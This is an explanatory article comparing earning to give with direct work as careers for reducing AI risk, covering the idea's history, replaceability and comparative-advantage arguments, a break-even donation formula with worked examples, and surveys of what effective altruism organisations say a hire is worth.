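# Earning to Give Versus Direct Work for Reducing AI Risk

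## What earning to give and direct work are

A person who wants to reduce the risk from advanced AI has two broad options, direct work and earning to give. Direct work means taking a job whose own output should reduce the risk, such as researching how to make AI systems safe or writing rules for the companies that build them. Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job and donating much of the extra income to fund other people's direct work. Most of the argument over which is better comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members compare ways of doing good and try to pick the most effective.

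The usual definition of earning to give comes from *Earning to give*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The person takes a job that pays more than they would otherwise have earned and that they believe is morally neutral or better. They give a large part of the extra earnings, typically 20% to 50% of their total salary, to organisations they think are highly effective. An accountant who gives 10% of her pay to charity does not meet this definition.

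The guide's main example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston. At Google he earned about $250,000 a year and gave away half. The head of a nonprofit earned around $65,000 at the time, so his $125,000 could cover nearly two such salaries. About half of what he and his wife gave went to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health. An engineer on the same pay would be earning to give for AI safety if they gave the $125,000 to a nonprofit studying how AI models deceive their users.

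Kaufman has also tried direct work on AI. In *Trying to Do More Good*, a talk at his old school, Kaufman (2024) described a research project of his own that he worked on for two months in 2017. Some people he knew through effective altruism feared that AI could cause major problems, while AI researchers he knew from his student days thought these fears were science fiction. To find out why they disagreed, he interviewed people on both sides, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He published notes on many of the conversations and thinks the notes helped others, but he made almost no progress on the core disagreement and found the work lonely.

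### Kinds of direct work, and who pays for it

Technical research is the kind of direct work outsiders think of first. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes its aim as finding technical solutions that prevent AI systems from "carrying out dangerous behaviour". Some researchers work at nonprofits and universities. Others work on safety teams inside the AI companies, where they are close to the newest models but are paid by the firms whose products worry them.

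Policy work starts with research into what companies and governments could do. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an older overview of the field, points out that somebody then has to put the policies in place, which is a job for civil servants, regulators and political staff. Operations staff hire people, keep the accounts and run the offices. Grantmakers find, judge and approve projects for a funder. They contribute judgement rather than their own money, which distinguishes their work from earning to give. 80,000 Hours' current list of AI careers also includes security, advocacy and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing new people into the field. It lists earning to give separately, alongside journalism and founding new organisations. Many direct-work jobs need no technical training, as Zershaaneh Qureshi stresses in her introduction to a 2026 podcast episode on careers in AI risk.

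Foundations, individuals, AI companies and governments fund this work. Philanthropic foundations support much of the nonprofit work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, a private foundation. It is also the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours, the best-known adviser on this career choice. Individual donors range from salaried engineers to people with fortunes. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments pay officials, public testing bodies and some academic researchers. A private donor can easily fund a nonprofit but can do very little for a ministry or a company's safety team, so the choice between giving money and giving labour exists mainly where nonprofits do the work.

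### From Wesley to 80,000 Hours

Advocates of earning to give like to trace it back to *The Use of Money*, a 1760 sermon by John Wesley, the founder of Methodism. Wesley gave his followers three rules: gain all you can, save all you can, give all you can. He heavily qualified the first, saying that nobody should earn money by harming their health, their conscience or a neighbour's welfare, and he counted sellers of spirits among the poisoners. By saving he meant spending little, not piling money up, and he told his followers that keeping money in a chest or in the Bank of England was no better than throwing it into the sea.

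He seems to have lived by this. Kaufman (2013), in *History of Earning to Give III*, reports that Wesley lived on £28 a year from 1731 until his death in 1791 and gave away the rest, while his income rose from £30 to £1,400. The sermon's modern editor writes that he could not persuade the Methodists on this point. Wesley was also talking to people who were already in business. He did not ask anyone to leave charitable work for a better-paid trade, the step that makes the modern idea controversial. Friedrich Engels, whom 80,000 Hours also mentions, may be a closer fit. He worked in textile management to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

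In philosophy, this line of thought starts with Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", written during the civil war in East Pakistan, on what affluent people owe to the very poor. According to *International Aid*, an essay critical of both men, the article inspired Peter Unger to write his own book, *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). Unger held that it is seriously wrong for well-off people not to promptly send nearly all their wealth to groups like UNICEF and Oxfam. His one qualification was that donors should not wreck their ability to give later, so a successful entrepreneur should split his profits between efficient investment in the business and the relief of suffering.

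Unger then applied the duty to the choice of a job. *History of "Earning to Give"* (Kaufman, 2012) quotes a passage in which he considers a senior professor of corporate law. She could leave the university for a top firm, where she would enjoy her work less but earn far more, and donate most of her earnings. Unger concluded that it is seriously wrong for many able legal academics not to do so. He also told fellow philosophers who were not yet well established to look for work in fields with more money.

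The activists who took up the idea in the 2000s made a more practical case. Jack Norris, co-founder of the animal group Vegan Outreach, wrote in 2004 that people in ordinary jobs could help animals a great deal by funding the movement. Brian Tomasik, who got the idea partly from Norris, compared the two paths in his 2006 essay *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*. He argues that donations from a corporate job can pay for new nonprofit employees, whereas someone who joins a nonprofit may partly be replacing another applicant. He does not recommend the corporate path to everyone. Tomasik also suggested the name "earning to give" on a mailing list, after Kaufman found 80,000 Hours' term "professional philanthropy" misleading and asked around for something clearer.

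The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest early defence of earning to give in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie with two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year, or she can take a lucrative job at an expected $150,000, donate two thirds of it, and live on the remaining $50,000. MacAskill claims that the second choice is typically ethically better, provided there is no strong moral objection to the job itself.

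MacAskill argues that $100,000 a year pays for two charity workers, whereas Sophie could only have been one. Donors can also fund whichever cause is best, while job seekers are limited to the jobs available. He cites a finding from global health that the best programmes produce 60 times as much benefit as the median one for the same resources. Beliefs about what is best will also change over a thirty-year career, and a donor can quickly redirect her gifts, but a specialist in poverty relief cannot easily become a specialist in green technology. His remaining argument, about replaceability, has been the most influential and has also caused the most problems.

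### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is what would have happened if a person had not taken the job or made the gift. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the post down, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients. Her impact is the difference between the two outcomes, which is probably fewer than 100 lives. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same good in her place.

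In MacAskill's example, Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and the next candidate would save nine, so her value over replacement is one life a week. Somebody would replace her in the lucrative job too, but that person would probably donate very little, so almost none of her donations would have been made without her.

He then multiplies his arguments together. His guess, which he calls conservative, is that a typical graduate could fund two workers, at charities ten times more cost-effective than the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. Write *n* for the number of workers her gifts pay for, *c* for how much better their charity is, and *r* for the share of her own work that would have happened anyway. Then:

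donor's impact ÷ worker's impact = (*n* × *c*) ÷ (1 − *r*) = (2 × 10) ÷ 0.5 = 40

The result depends heavily on the inputs. With the replacement rate from the ten-lives example, where *r* is 0.9, earning to give is 200 times better. If Sophie can get a job at a charity as good as the one she would fund, and nobody else could do that job, the figure drops to 2. If, in addition, her gifts cover only half the cost of a worker, it drops to one half, and she should take the charity job. The factor of ten accounts for much of the advantage of earning to give, and it comes from global health, where researchers can count illness and deaths. AI safety has no comparable unit. Someone who picks a direct job for its impact can also be as selective about employers as a donor is about charities, though she still has to get hired.

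Two years later MacAskill's own organisation, 80,000 Hours, backed away from the replaceability argument. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) said the argument shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, so the impact may still be large. There are good reasons to think the reduction is often modest. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty, or the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up. Organisations often say they struggle to hire, and the runner-up is free to do good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised for oversimplifying and worried that it had discouraged some people from taking jobs in high-impact organisations. It still recommended earning to give for some people, but on other grounds, chiefly that some are unusually good at making money and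 that donations are flexible.

Donors can be replaceable too, since another donor may fund a popular charity if they don't. In the passage on replaceability, MacAskill asks who would take Sophie's lucrative job if she declined it, but not who else would fund the charity. When Kaufman first gave to 80,000 Hours in 2012, his gift made a significant difference to the money it had. By 2017 many other people had seen the value of its work and, as he told the students, "they needed my money less".

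### Short of money or short of people

An organisation is funding-constrained when lack of money is the main thing holding it back. It knows whom it would hire and what they would do, but cannot pay them. It is talent-constrained when it has money, or could easily raise it, but cannot find suitable people. People also use these terms for whole fields.

Much of the disagreement over the two paths is about whether organisations are short of money or of suitable people at a given time. MacAskill's calculation assumes that donating the equivalent of a salary adds a worker. That is about right when an organisation has good candidates waiting, and a newcomer who takes one of its few paid posts then mostly displaces another good applicant. When an organisation has searched for a year and found nobody, an extra $100,000 may go unspent, and a person who can do the job is nearly irreplaceable. 80,000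 Hours accordingly says that earning to give is most worth considering in certain circumstances, including when someone wants to help an area that is short of funding, though it does not think the path is typically the best way to have an impact.

Jobs can be hard to get even when organisations are short of talent. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a job seeker who had heard of "talent gaps" at effective altruism organisations and expected that a generally capable applicant would find work there without much trouble. But the gap may be for a research lead with ten years' experience, and a group that badly needs one can still turn away hundreds of junior applicants. Funding can be just as uneven, with a large funder backing established groups while a new one cannot pay its first employee.

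### Doing both

Few people have to choose permanently between earning to give and direct work. Kaufman earned to give from 2009 to 2017, then left Google for Wave, which was trying to build a mobile money system in Ethiopia. The project failed within months and he lost the job. He ran for city council in his home town for three days, found that he disliked it, and then spent his two months on AI risk. Late in 2017 he went back to Google and to giving away half his pay. He was a little sad about it, because the causes he cared about most had more money by then and he expected his gifts to do less good. In 2022 he left again for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a nonprofit that looks for signs of new pandemics in wastewater. He and his wife now expect most of their impact to come from their work.

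Others earn first on purpose, to pick up skills they can later use in a direct job. People in direct work often donate from their salaries too. Many 80,000 Hours staff have pledged 10% of their income, and some AI safety jobs pay enough for people to give tens of thousands of dollars a year. Kaufman still gives half of his income, which is now much smaller. He is not sure this makes sense, since donors pay his salary, and he has wondered whether he should ask for a lower salary instead.

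## How to compare a donation with a year of work

A convenient way to compare a donation with a year of work is to measure both in dollars given to the organisation that wants to hire. If a safety nonprofit would be equally happy to have someone for a year or to receive $200,000, that person's year is worth $200,000 to it.

This unit also lets people avoid a very difficult estimate. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year university student, estimated that a new safety researcher would have to give about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities to do as much good, assuming a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe. Assuming a 0.38% chance halved the amount. The student later learned that the forecasters credited with the 0.75% had said 25%, which would multiply the result roughly thirtyfold on the same arithmetic. Someone choosing between doing AI safety work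 and funding it can mostly ignore the chance of catastrophe, because a larger risk makes the work and the donation more valuable in the same proportion.

### The break-even donation

The comparison has five terms, all except *m* in dollars a year:

- *V* is the person's value over replacement in the direct job, meaning how much more they would achieve than the next-best candidate.
- *D* is the value of what that candidate, once displaced, does instead.
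- *G* is the extra money the person would donate each year if they took the paid job.
- *m* is what a marginal dollar of those donations achieves, compared with a dollar given to the hiring organisation. If they give to that same organisation, *m* is 1.
- *H* is any harm the paid job does.

Direct work is then worth *V* + *D*, and earning to give is worth (*G* × *m*) − *H*. Setting the two equal and solving for *G* gives the break-even donation:

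break-even *G* = (*V* + *D* + *H*) ÷ *m*

A person does more good in the direct job unless they could donate more than this amount by earning to give.

If the organisation would leave the post empty, it would keep the salary, so *V* is the full value of the person's work minus their pay. *G* counts only what the person would give beyond their donations from a nonprofit salary. It should also be averaged over the possible outcomes because, as MacAskill acknowledged, many people who aim for a lucrative job never get one. *V* can be negative. A commenter on the student's post believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If that is right, a year of such work does harm, and so does a donation that pays for it.

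You can estimate *V* by asking the employer. Cale's *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?* (2022) recommends asking whether it would rather hire you, or hire its next-best candidate and receive your donation. The employer has already met the other candidates, so its answer accounts for who would replace you. A commenter there proposed a formula much like the one above, but it leaves out what the displaced candidate would do instead. An employer's answer usually leaves this out too, because employers aren't concerned with what rejected applicants do next.

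### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a safety nonprofit offers a software engineer $150,000 a year to work as a research engineer, building tools and running experiments for researchers. She could instead take a commercial job that would let her donate $310,000 a year. All the figures here are invented and deliberately close together, so that small changes matter.

The nonprofit thinks her work would be worth $500,000 a year and the runner-up's $300,000, so *V* is $200,000. The runner-up would go to another safety group and add $50,000 of value there, so *D* is $50,000. She would give $10,000 a year even on the nonprofit salary, so *G* is $300,000. She would donate to the same nonprofit, so *m* is 1. She puts the harm of the commercial job at $20,000.

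Direct work = $200,000 + $50,000 = $250,000

Earning to give = ($300,000 × 1) − $20,000 = $280,000

Earning to give is worth $30,000 more than direct work, and the break-even donation is $270,000. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held fixed, for direct work to be worth more.

| Term | Starting value | Direct work wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *V*, value over replacement | $200,000 | above $230,000 |
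| *D*, what the displaced candidate does | $50,000 | above $80,000 |
| *G*, extra donations | $300,000 | below $270,000 |
| *m*, value of a marginal dollar | 1 | below 0.9 |
| *H*, harm of the paid job | $20,000 | above $50,000 |

*V* is the least certain of these because it is the difference between two large guesses. If the nonprofit thinks the runner-up's work is worth $260,000 instead of $300,000, *V* rises to $240,000 and she should take the nonprofit job. *H* could also be far larger than $20,000 if the commercial job speeds up dangerous AI.

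If there is no acceptable runner-up and she declines the job, the nonprofit loses $500,000 of work but saves $150,000 in salary, so *V* is $350,000. Taking the job would displace nobody, so *D* is zero, and direct work is worth $70,000 more than earning to give. If she doesn't know whether the post would otherwise stay empty, let *p* be the chance that it would. Direct work is then worth $250,000 + ($100,000 × *p*), which is more than earning to give if *p* is above 30%.

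If she finds a small group that can do twice as much with each dollar, *m* is 2 and the break-even donation falls to $135,000.

### The replaceability argument

In the formula's terms, MacAskill's case for earning to give is that *V* is small, nearly all of *G* counts and *m* is high. He leaves out *D*, but notes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than he describes.

He calls his conclusion about choices like Sophie's the "Weak Claim". It covers only careers he considers "morally innocuous", such as engineering, private medicine and flying planes. His "Strong Claim" is that giving through a better-paid but morally controversial career is often better than giving through an innocuous one. He uses replaceability again here, to argue that somebody else would have done much of the harm anyway.

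Neither claim means everyone should earn to give, since donors need charity workers to fund. According to *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*, MacAskill later objected that people treated earning to give as the best option when he meant it as a baseline. On that reading, a direct job should have to do more good than the donation, and some direct jobs will.

**The displaced candidate.** Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and their replacement. The runner-up who loses one job takes another, pushing out someone else, who takes a third. If the number of jobs in the field is fixed, the person who finally drops out is the weakest one who would otherwise have got in. The gap between a strong applicant and that person can be much larger than the gap between the applicant and the runner-up, and *D* is meant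 to capture the difference.

The value of *D* depends on what goals the displaced people work toward. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that when someone takes a job a similar candidate would have filled, the main effect may be to advance the priorities of the people displaced, which can differ a lot from those of the person hired. If the engineer's runner-up instead works on a problem the engineer thinks is unimportant, *D* is close to zero for her and the case for earning to give is stronger.

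**How many jobs there are.** MacAskill's example assumes that the charity employs the same number of people whether or not Sophie applies. Standard economics suggests otherwise. When one more person is willing to do a kind of work, pay falls very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some other workers leave for other fields. On average, the number of jobs grows by:

extra jobs = *e*(demand) ÷ (*e*(demand) + *e*(supply))

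Each *e* is an elasticity, a measure of how strongly employers (demand) or workers (supply) respond to a change in pay. The result lies between zero and one. If both sides respond equally, two new applicants create one new job on average. A single applicant usually has no effect on hiring, but occasionally the change in pay leads an employer to hire one more person. The result is the average across all cases, including those where nothing changes.

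80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives rough estimates of how many jobs a person adds to a field by joining it. Joining banking or consultancy probably adds less than half a job, because people there can easily move to other well-paid work. Joining the charity sector may add between half a job and one, because people who want charity work tend to stay even if pay falls. At a very specialised employer such as GiveWell, which has struggled to find people who meet its criteria, a new hire may add almost a whole job. In professions where licences cap the number of places, the figure is close to zero. These are informed guesses, since economists have few measurements for single industries, and they don't account for how well people do the jobs. Still, if an extra job is treated like a post that would otherwise be empty, half a job is above the 30% at which the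 engineer should choose the nonprofit.

Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that some employers, such as the trading firm Jane Street, a popular choice for earning to give, hire everyone who clears a bar. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place. Kuhn was mainly arguing against the excuse that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because someone else would do it, but one of his readers noted that good charities may also hire everyone who clears a bar. Another reader replied that the bar rises as more people enter a field, because firms can be choosier, and that this offsets part of what each newcomer adds.

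**Comparative advantage.** People pointed out that a talented graduate might expect to earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, which seems enough to employ several good researchers for life. In rough notes, Paul Christiano (2013), who later became known for AI safety research, asked why researchers as able as the donor would accept several times less than they could earn themselves. He thought that people tend to overestimate their own future earnings and underestimate how hard the research is. Good researchers do often accept low pay because they love the work, but a donor's money alone can't create a job they love.

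His model compares two people. Suppose your work would produce *w* for a project and you could earn *s* elsewhere, while a possible hire would produce *w′* and could earn *s′*. If you donate *s*, you can pay for *s* ÷ *s′* such people, who together produce *w′* × *s* ÷ *s′*. That beats doing the work yourself only if:

*w′* ÷ *s′* > *w* ÷ *s*

Earning to give is the better choice if the person you would fund produces more for the project than you would, relative to what each of you could earn elsewhere. This is a test of comparative advantage, so being better at both research and earning doesn't by itself favor either option. If you are twice as good at the research as the hire and could also earn twice as much elsewhere, the two options are equally good.

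Christiano concluded that most people who care about a project should lean towards working on it, unless they are particularly suited to a lucrative career. People who care about a project work harder in ways no manager can monitor, and it is hard to pay someone who doesn't care to do the same. But he wrote that earning can be the better choice when a person's skills have nothing to do with the project, when they are unusually willing to endure a miserable job that pays well, or when the project attracts more enthusiasts than it has money to employ. He suggested that if a project needs two workers for every donor, the third of its enthusiasts with the greatest comparative advantage in earning should earn.

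80,000 Hours' *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option* similarly argues that people who could earn around $500,000 a year in finance, without being specially suited to it, might achieve more in a direct job than the two or three average nonprofit workers their donations would pay for. Only about 1% of Americans earn that much, so these people must have strong skills that carry over to other work.

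The philosopher Amia Srinivasan rejects this kind of weighing. *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* quotes her argument that people shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects outweigh the bad, because "it's your life, and it matters, morally speaking, what you do with it". On her view, people shouldn't take some jobs, whatever the value of *G*. MacAskill had replied to an older version of this objection, arguing that many young people have no deep commitment against a lucrative industry and so wouldn't betray one by joining it.

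The replaceability argument has held up better for donations than for jobs. 80,000 Hours maintained in 2015 that when someone gives 30% or more of their income, the money very likely would not have gone to charity otherwise, because so few people give that much.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula uses dollars per year, but an organisation may give a single value for a hire's whole time there. If it says an engineer is worth $900,000 and expects her to stay three years, *V* is $300,000 a year. If it expects her to stay six years, *V* is $150,000 a year. A donor may also stop giving early, so the comparison depends on how long people stay on each path.

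It also treats money and labour as separate, when each makes the other more useful. A reader of Cale's post estimated that $1 million a year might pay for about nine independent researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, replied that if the donor was a senior machine-learning engineer, the nine junior researchers might prefer mentorship to money. The donation achieves less if nobody supervises the researchers, but a mentor has nobody to supervise unless someone pays them.

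A worker who gets two thirds as much done as another still needs about as much training and supervision, so Christiano considered such a worker much less than two thirds as valuable. An organisation short of managers might turn that worker down even if a donor covered the salary. This weakens a reply to Cale from Jack Lewars of the charity One for the World. Lewars suggested that an organisation offered $1 million a year should take the money, add $100,000 to the advertised salary and look for someone else. That works if the higher pay attracts an equally good candidate. Cale answered that many organisations would not raise pay that far, even if they had the money.

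Donations and direct work both have diminishing returns, but this hardly matters for most donors. *Counterfactual Giving*, a philosophy paper on how much to donate when your future income is uncertain, compares the median American lawyer's salary of $145,760 with the $557 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2023. Giving away the whole salary would change the total by less than 0.00003%, so it is reasonable to assume that twice the gift does twice the good. The assumption fails for a large gift to a small organisation. Suppose the engineer's nonprofit can use her first $200,000 at full value but gets only 60 cents of value from each dollar of the last $100,000. Her gifts are then worth $260,000, which is less than the direct job is worth. She could avoid this by splitting the money between several groups, which is harder to do with a year of full-time work.

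The effects on later years are harder to estimate. Christiano suspected that most of a person's earnings, and perhaps most of their impact, come late in a career, so an early job matters largely for the skills and connections it builds. Working on a project usually teaches more about that project, but skills from a conventional career are more likely to stay useful if the project turns out to be a mistake. If a year at the nonprofit made each of the engineer's next five years of safety work worth $10,000 more, and the commercial job had no such benefit, the extra $50,000 would change her choice. MacAskill recommended trying the lucrative path for a year or two because he thought moving from there into charity work was relatively easy. This preserves the option of direct work only if the direct job, or one like it, will still be available.

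A dollar is also worth different amounts to different organisations. A rich nonprofit with nobody left to hire may say it would need $1 million to give up a candidate, partly because it has little use for another $1 million. A group that cannot make payroll might say $100,000 for an equally good person. When Cale asked effective altruism organisations in general, not AI safety ones, their answers ranged from under $200,000 a year to sums in the millions. Comparing such figures requires first using *m* to convert them into the same organisation's dollars.

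Employers also have a reason to exaggerate. Christiano noted that an organisation gets the full benefit of the people it hires but can't be sure a donor will keep giving to it, or give to it at all. For the donor, the freedom to give elsewhere is an advantage. He thought it was better to ask an employer what its marginal hire is like, and whether that person seems more or less suited to the job than you are, relative to their other options. An employer can answer that from what it knows, which leaves the donor to judge where the money would do the most good.

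## What organisations say a hire is worth in dollars

Since 2017, researchers have several times asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much money they would accept in place of a hire. Most of these leaders did not run AI safety groups. Their organisations also worked on global health, animal welfare and building the movement, so leaders of AI safety nonprofits might give quite different figures.

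The wording of the question also greatly affects the answers. In 2024, one small group of leaders put the average value of a junior hire at anywhere from $89,000 to $2 million, depending on what they were asked to compare.

### The 2017 and 2018 surveys

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people, most of them senior staff at 17 organisations, including GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours itself and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety nonprofit. Each respondent thought of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and said how much money they would have needed that day to be indifferent about the person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for another three years.

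The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The averages were higher, at $1.2 million and $7.6 million, but the senior average drops to $3.6 million without one very large answer.

80,000 Hours repeated the exercise in June 2018 with 37 people, about two thirds of those it approached, and published the results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). This time the leaders named the sum that would make them indifferent about a recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The table uses the 2018 article's figures for both years. The article's averages for 2017 are slightly higher than those first published.

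| Hire and year | 10th percentile | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3m | $1.0m |
| Junior, 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05m | $3.21m |
| Senior, 2017 | $500,000 | $1.0m | $8.2m | $19m |
| Senior, 2018 | $380,000 | $3.0m | $7.4m | $20m |

The junior posts included research assistant, events organiser and web developer, while the senior ones included director of research and chief executive. In 2018, nine of the 27 leaders who put a value on a senior hire said $10 million or more. Almost nobody gave an answer close to the average. In 2017, a few huge answers pushed the average for a junior hire above the 90th percentile.

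Answers to other questions also suggested that people were scarcer than money, though less strongly. In 2018 the leaders rated how much a lack of talent held their organisations back at 2.8 out of 4, and a lack of funding at 1.5. Their average guess in 2017 was that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 36% more good, and doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 48% more. That mild preference for people is hard to reconcile with turning down $7 million to keep a director.

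80,000 Hours had little confidence in the dollar figures and told readers not to change their views much because of them. Most respondents had answered quickly, and some had seen the previous year's results, which may have influenced their answers.

### The 2024 survey

The research nonprofit Rethink Priorities put different questions to 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for decision-makers in the organisations that build the effective altruism movement. It asked them to imagine a typical hiring round for a junior post and another for a senior one. For each, they said how much money would exactly make up for hiring their second-choice applicant instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post unfilled.

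They then imagined someone with the same potential lifetime impact as one of their typical hires, and said how much money the whole community would need to receive to be just as happy as if that person had joined the movement. The money might, for instance, be added to a major funder's reserves.

| What the leaders compared | Junior, average | Senior, average |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice applicant with second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
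| First-choice applicant with an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A person of this kind joining the community with extra money for a funder | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

On average, the leaders thought that hiring their second-choice applicant for a senior post was worth $994,722 more than leaving the post empty. Median values for senior staff were four to five times those for junior staff on every question, and Rethink Priorities suspected that the pay gap is often smaller.

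The organisers had chosen the attendees partly for their role in decisions about branding and funding, so the group did not represent even effective altruism as a whole. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and some complained that these questions were hard to understand. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter version to other organisations, where only about five people answered the questions on hires. Their valuations were no lower than the attendees'.

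The average for a junior hire was $272,222 in 2024, compared with about $1 million in 2017 and 2018, but the older questions described a much bigger loss. Leaders had to imagine that someone they had already found and trained could not work for them or anyone else for three years, and they were not asked to allow for a replacement. In 2024, they compared applicants they had not yet hired, and a rejected applicant was free to work elsewhere.

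The organisations may also have needed money more in 2024. Those at the forum said they could productively use another $86 million over the next year, with a median of $5 million each. An organisation short of money should accept less of it in exchange for an employee, so part of the fall could be real. The wording and the respondents both changed between the surveys, so it is impossible to tell how large that part is.

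The values for a new member of the community are close to the old ones, but they cover a whole career instead of three years. Rethink Priorities used them to judge recruitment projects. A project that each year brings in one typical junior employee who would not otherwise have joined would seem to justify an annual budget of $2 million.

### What the figures imply for a career choice

The survey figures can be used for *V*, a person's value over replacement, in the previous section's formula for the break-even donation, (*V* + *D* + *H*) ÷ *m*. *H* is the harm done by the higher-paid job, so it raises the amount a donor has to give to match the direct job.

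Suppose that a hire stays three years, that the higher-paid job does no harm, and that the person would donate to the same organisation, so that *H* is 0 and *m* is 1. The 2024 questions gave no time period, so the calculation also has to assume that leaders were thinking of the whole three-year stay. If the displaced runner-up does nothing useful, *D* is 0 as well, and the average answers give:

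junior break-even = $88,737 ÷ 3 ≈ $29,600 a year

senior break-even = $455,278 ÷ 3 ≈ $151,800 a year

The other questions lead to very different results.

| Question used | Junior, per year | Senior, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, compared with second choice, average | $29,600 | $151,800 |
| 2024, compared with an empty post, average | $90,700 | $483,300 |
| 2018, recent hire stops all work, median | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
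| 2018, recent hire stops all work, average | $350,000 | $2,467,000 |

Suppose someone with an offer of a junior post could instead donate an extra $100,000 a year. If the organisation would otherwise hire the runner-up, her donations would do more than three times as much good as her taking the job. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the two options would be nearly equal. On the 2018 average, the job would be worth three and a half times the donations.

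The comparison with the runner-up is the right starting point for most people with an offer, since most organisations have a second choice. The true figure is above $29,600, by an amount that depends mainly on *D*. If the runner-up does equally good work at another group that would otherwise have had nobody, the break-even rises to the empty-post figure of $90,700. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018) illustrated the same range with invented numbers, in which one applicant would produce $500,000 of value a year and the next $400,000. On those numbers, the organisation should pay at most $100,000 a year to have the better one apply, but that application is worth nearly $500,000 a year to the world if the other applicant finds something almost as useful to do.

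The commenter used to think that runners-up usually found such work. By late 2018 he thought they would more likely than not spend a long time unemployed, or keep their ordinary jobs and donate fairly modest sums. He based this on private knowledge of who was failing to get junior jobs, people he considered very able. If he was right, the break-even for junior posts is close to the lower figure.

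Leaders may not have subtracted salary from the empty-post figures, although they should have, because an organisation that leaves a post empty keeps that money. Rethink Priorities noted that the median value of a second-choice junior applicant, $95,000, may barely cover what a hire costs, which makes sense only if the answers are values before costs. If so, a junior hire worth $90,700 a year who costs $90,000 a year adds almost nothing, and even a small donation would do more good. The comparison with a runner-up avoids this problem because the organisation would pay either applicant about the same.

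The annual break-even is inversely proportional to the assumed length of stay. For a junior hire compared with the runner-up, it is $14,800 a year if leaders had a six-year stay in mind and $88,700 if they were thinking of one year.

The 2018 question fits the narrower case of an employee who is thinking of leaving a direct job to earn to give. Her employer has already found and trained her, and she would stop doing direct work altogether. Even then, the figure is too high if her employer could replace her within a few months.

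The values for joining the community do not belong in the formula, because someone choosing between two careers to reduce AI risk has already joined and would remain a member as a donor. Dividing $2,037,500 by three to get a break-even of $679,000 a year would measure the benefit of recruiting her and spread a lifetime's impact over three years.

### Figures for AI safety roles

80,000 Hours also asked 18 of its 2018 respondents how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add someone to the community who could fill a particular job outside the respondents' own organisations. For someone able to get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, the median answer was $2.5 million and the average $3.3 million. For someone able to join an AI strategy team at a place like OpenAI or DeepMind, the median was $1.4 million. For someone able to get an AI-related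 job as a senior security official in the US government, the median was $2.5 million and the average $11.8 million.

These figures are also about adding a new person, so they have the same problem as the 2024 community values. 80,000 Hours explained that the answers also depend on what people thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined it cutting that year's grants for AI safety and similar work. Others may have imagined it cutting its least valuable future grant, perhaps for global health thirty years later, and would have put a much higher price on the recruit.

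A later informal survey produced a far lower figure. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in making grants for it, to compare various outcomes a funder might bring about. They valued each one relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He kept 50 of the 61 responses and dropped most of the others because the readers had failed a comprehension check. In the median answer, $1 million for a sensible grantmaker who shared the reader's values was worth eight extra researchers, or $125,000 each.

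That is a twentieth of the 2018 median for a technical safety researcher, although both figures are for adding one person to the field. Some of the difference arises because the 2018 respondents were valuing someone good enough for a job at a leading laboratory or institute, while a typical graduate of a training programme may never get one. The money was different too, since a good AI safety grantmaker may achieve more with a dollar than a very large foundation does with its last dollar.

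If the $125,000 figure is roughly right, someone who expects to be a typical new researcher could match the value of joining the field with one large donation, but an exceptional researcher could not. One reader who discussed the results thought that people he would praise in the same terms might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more.

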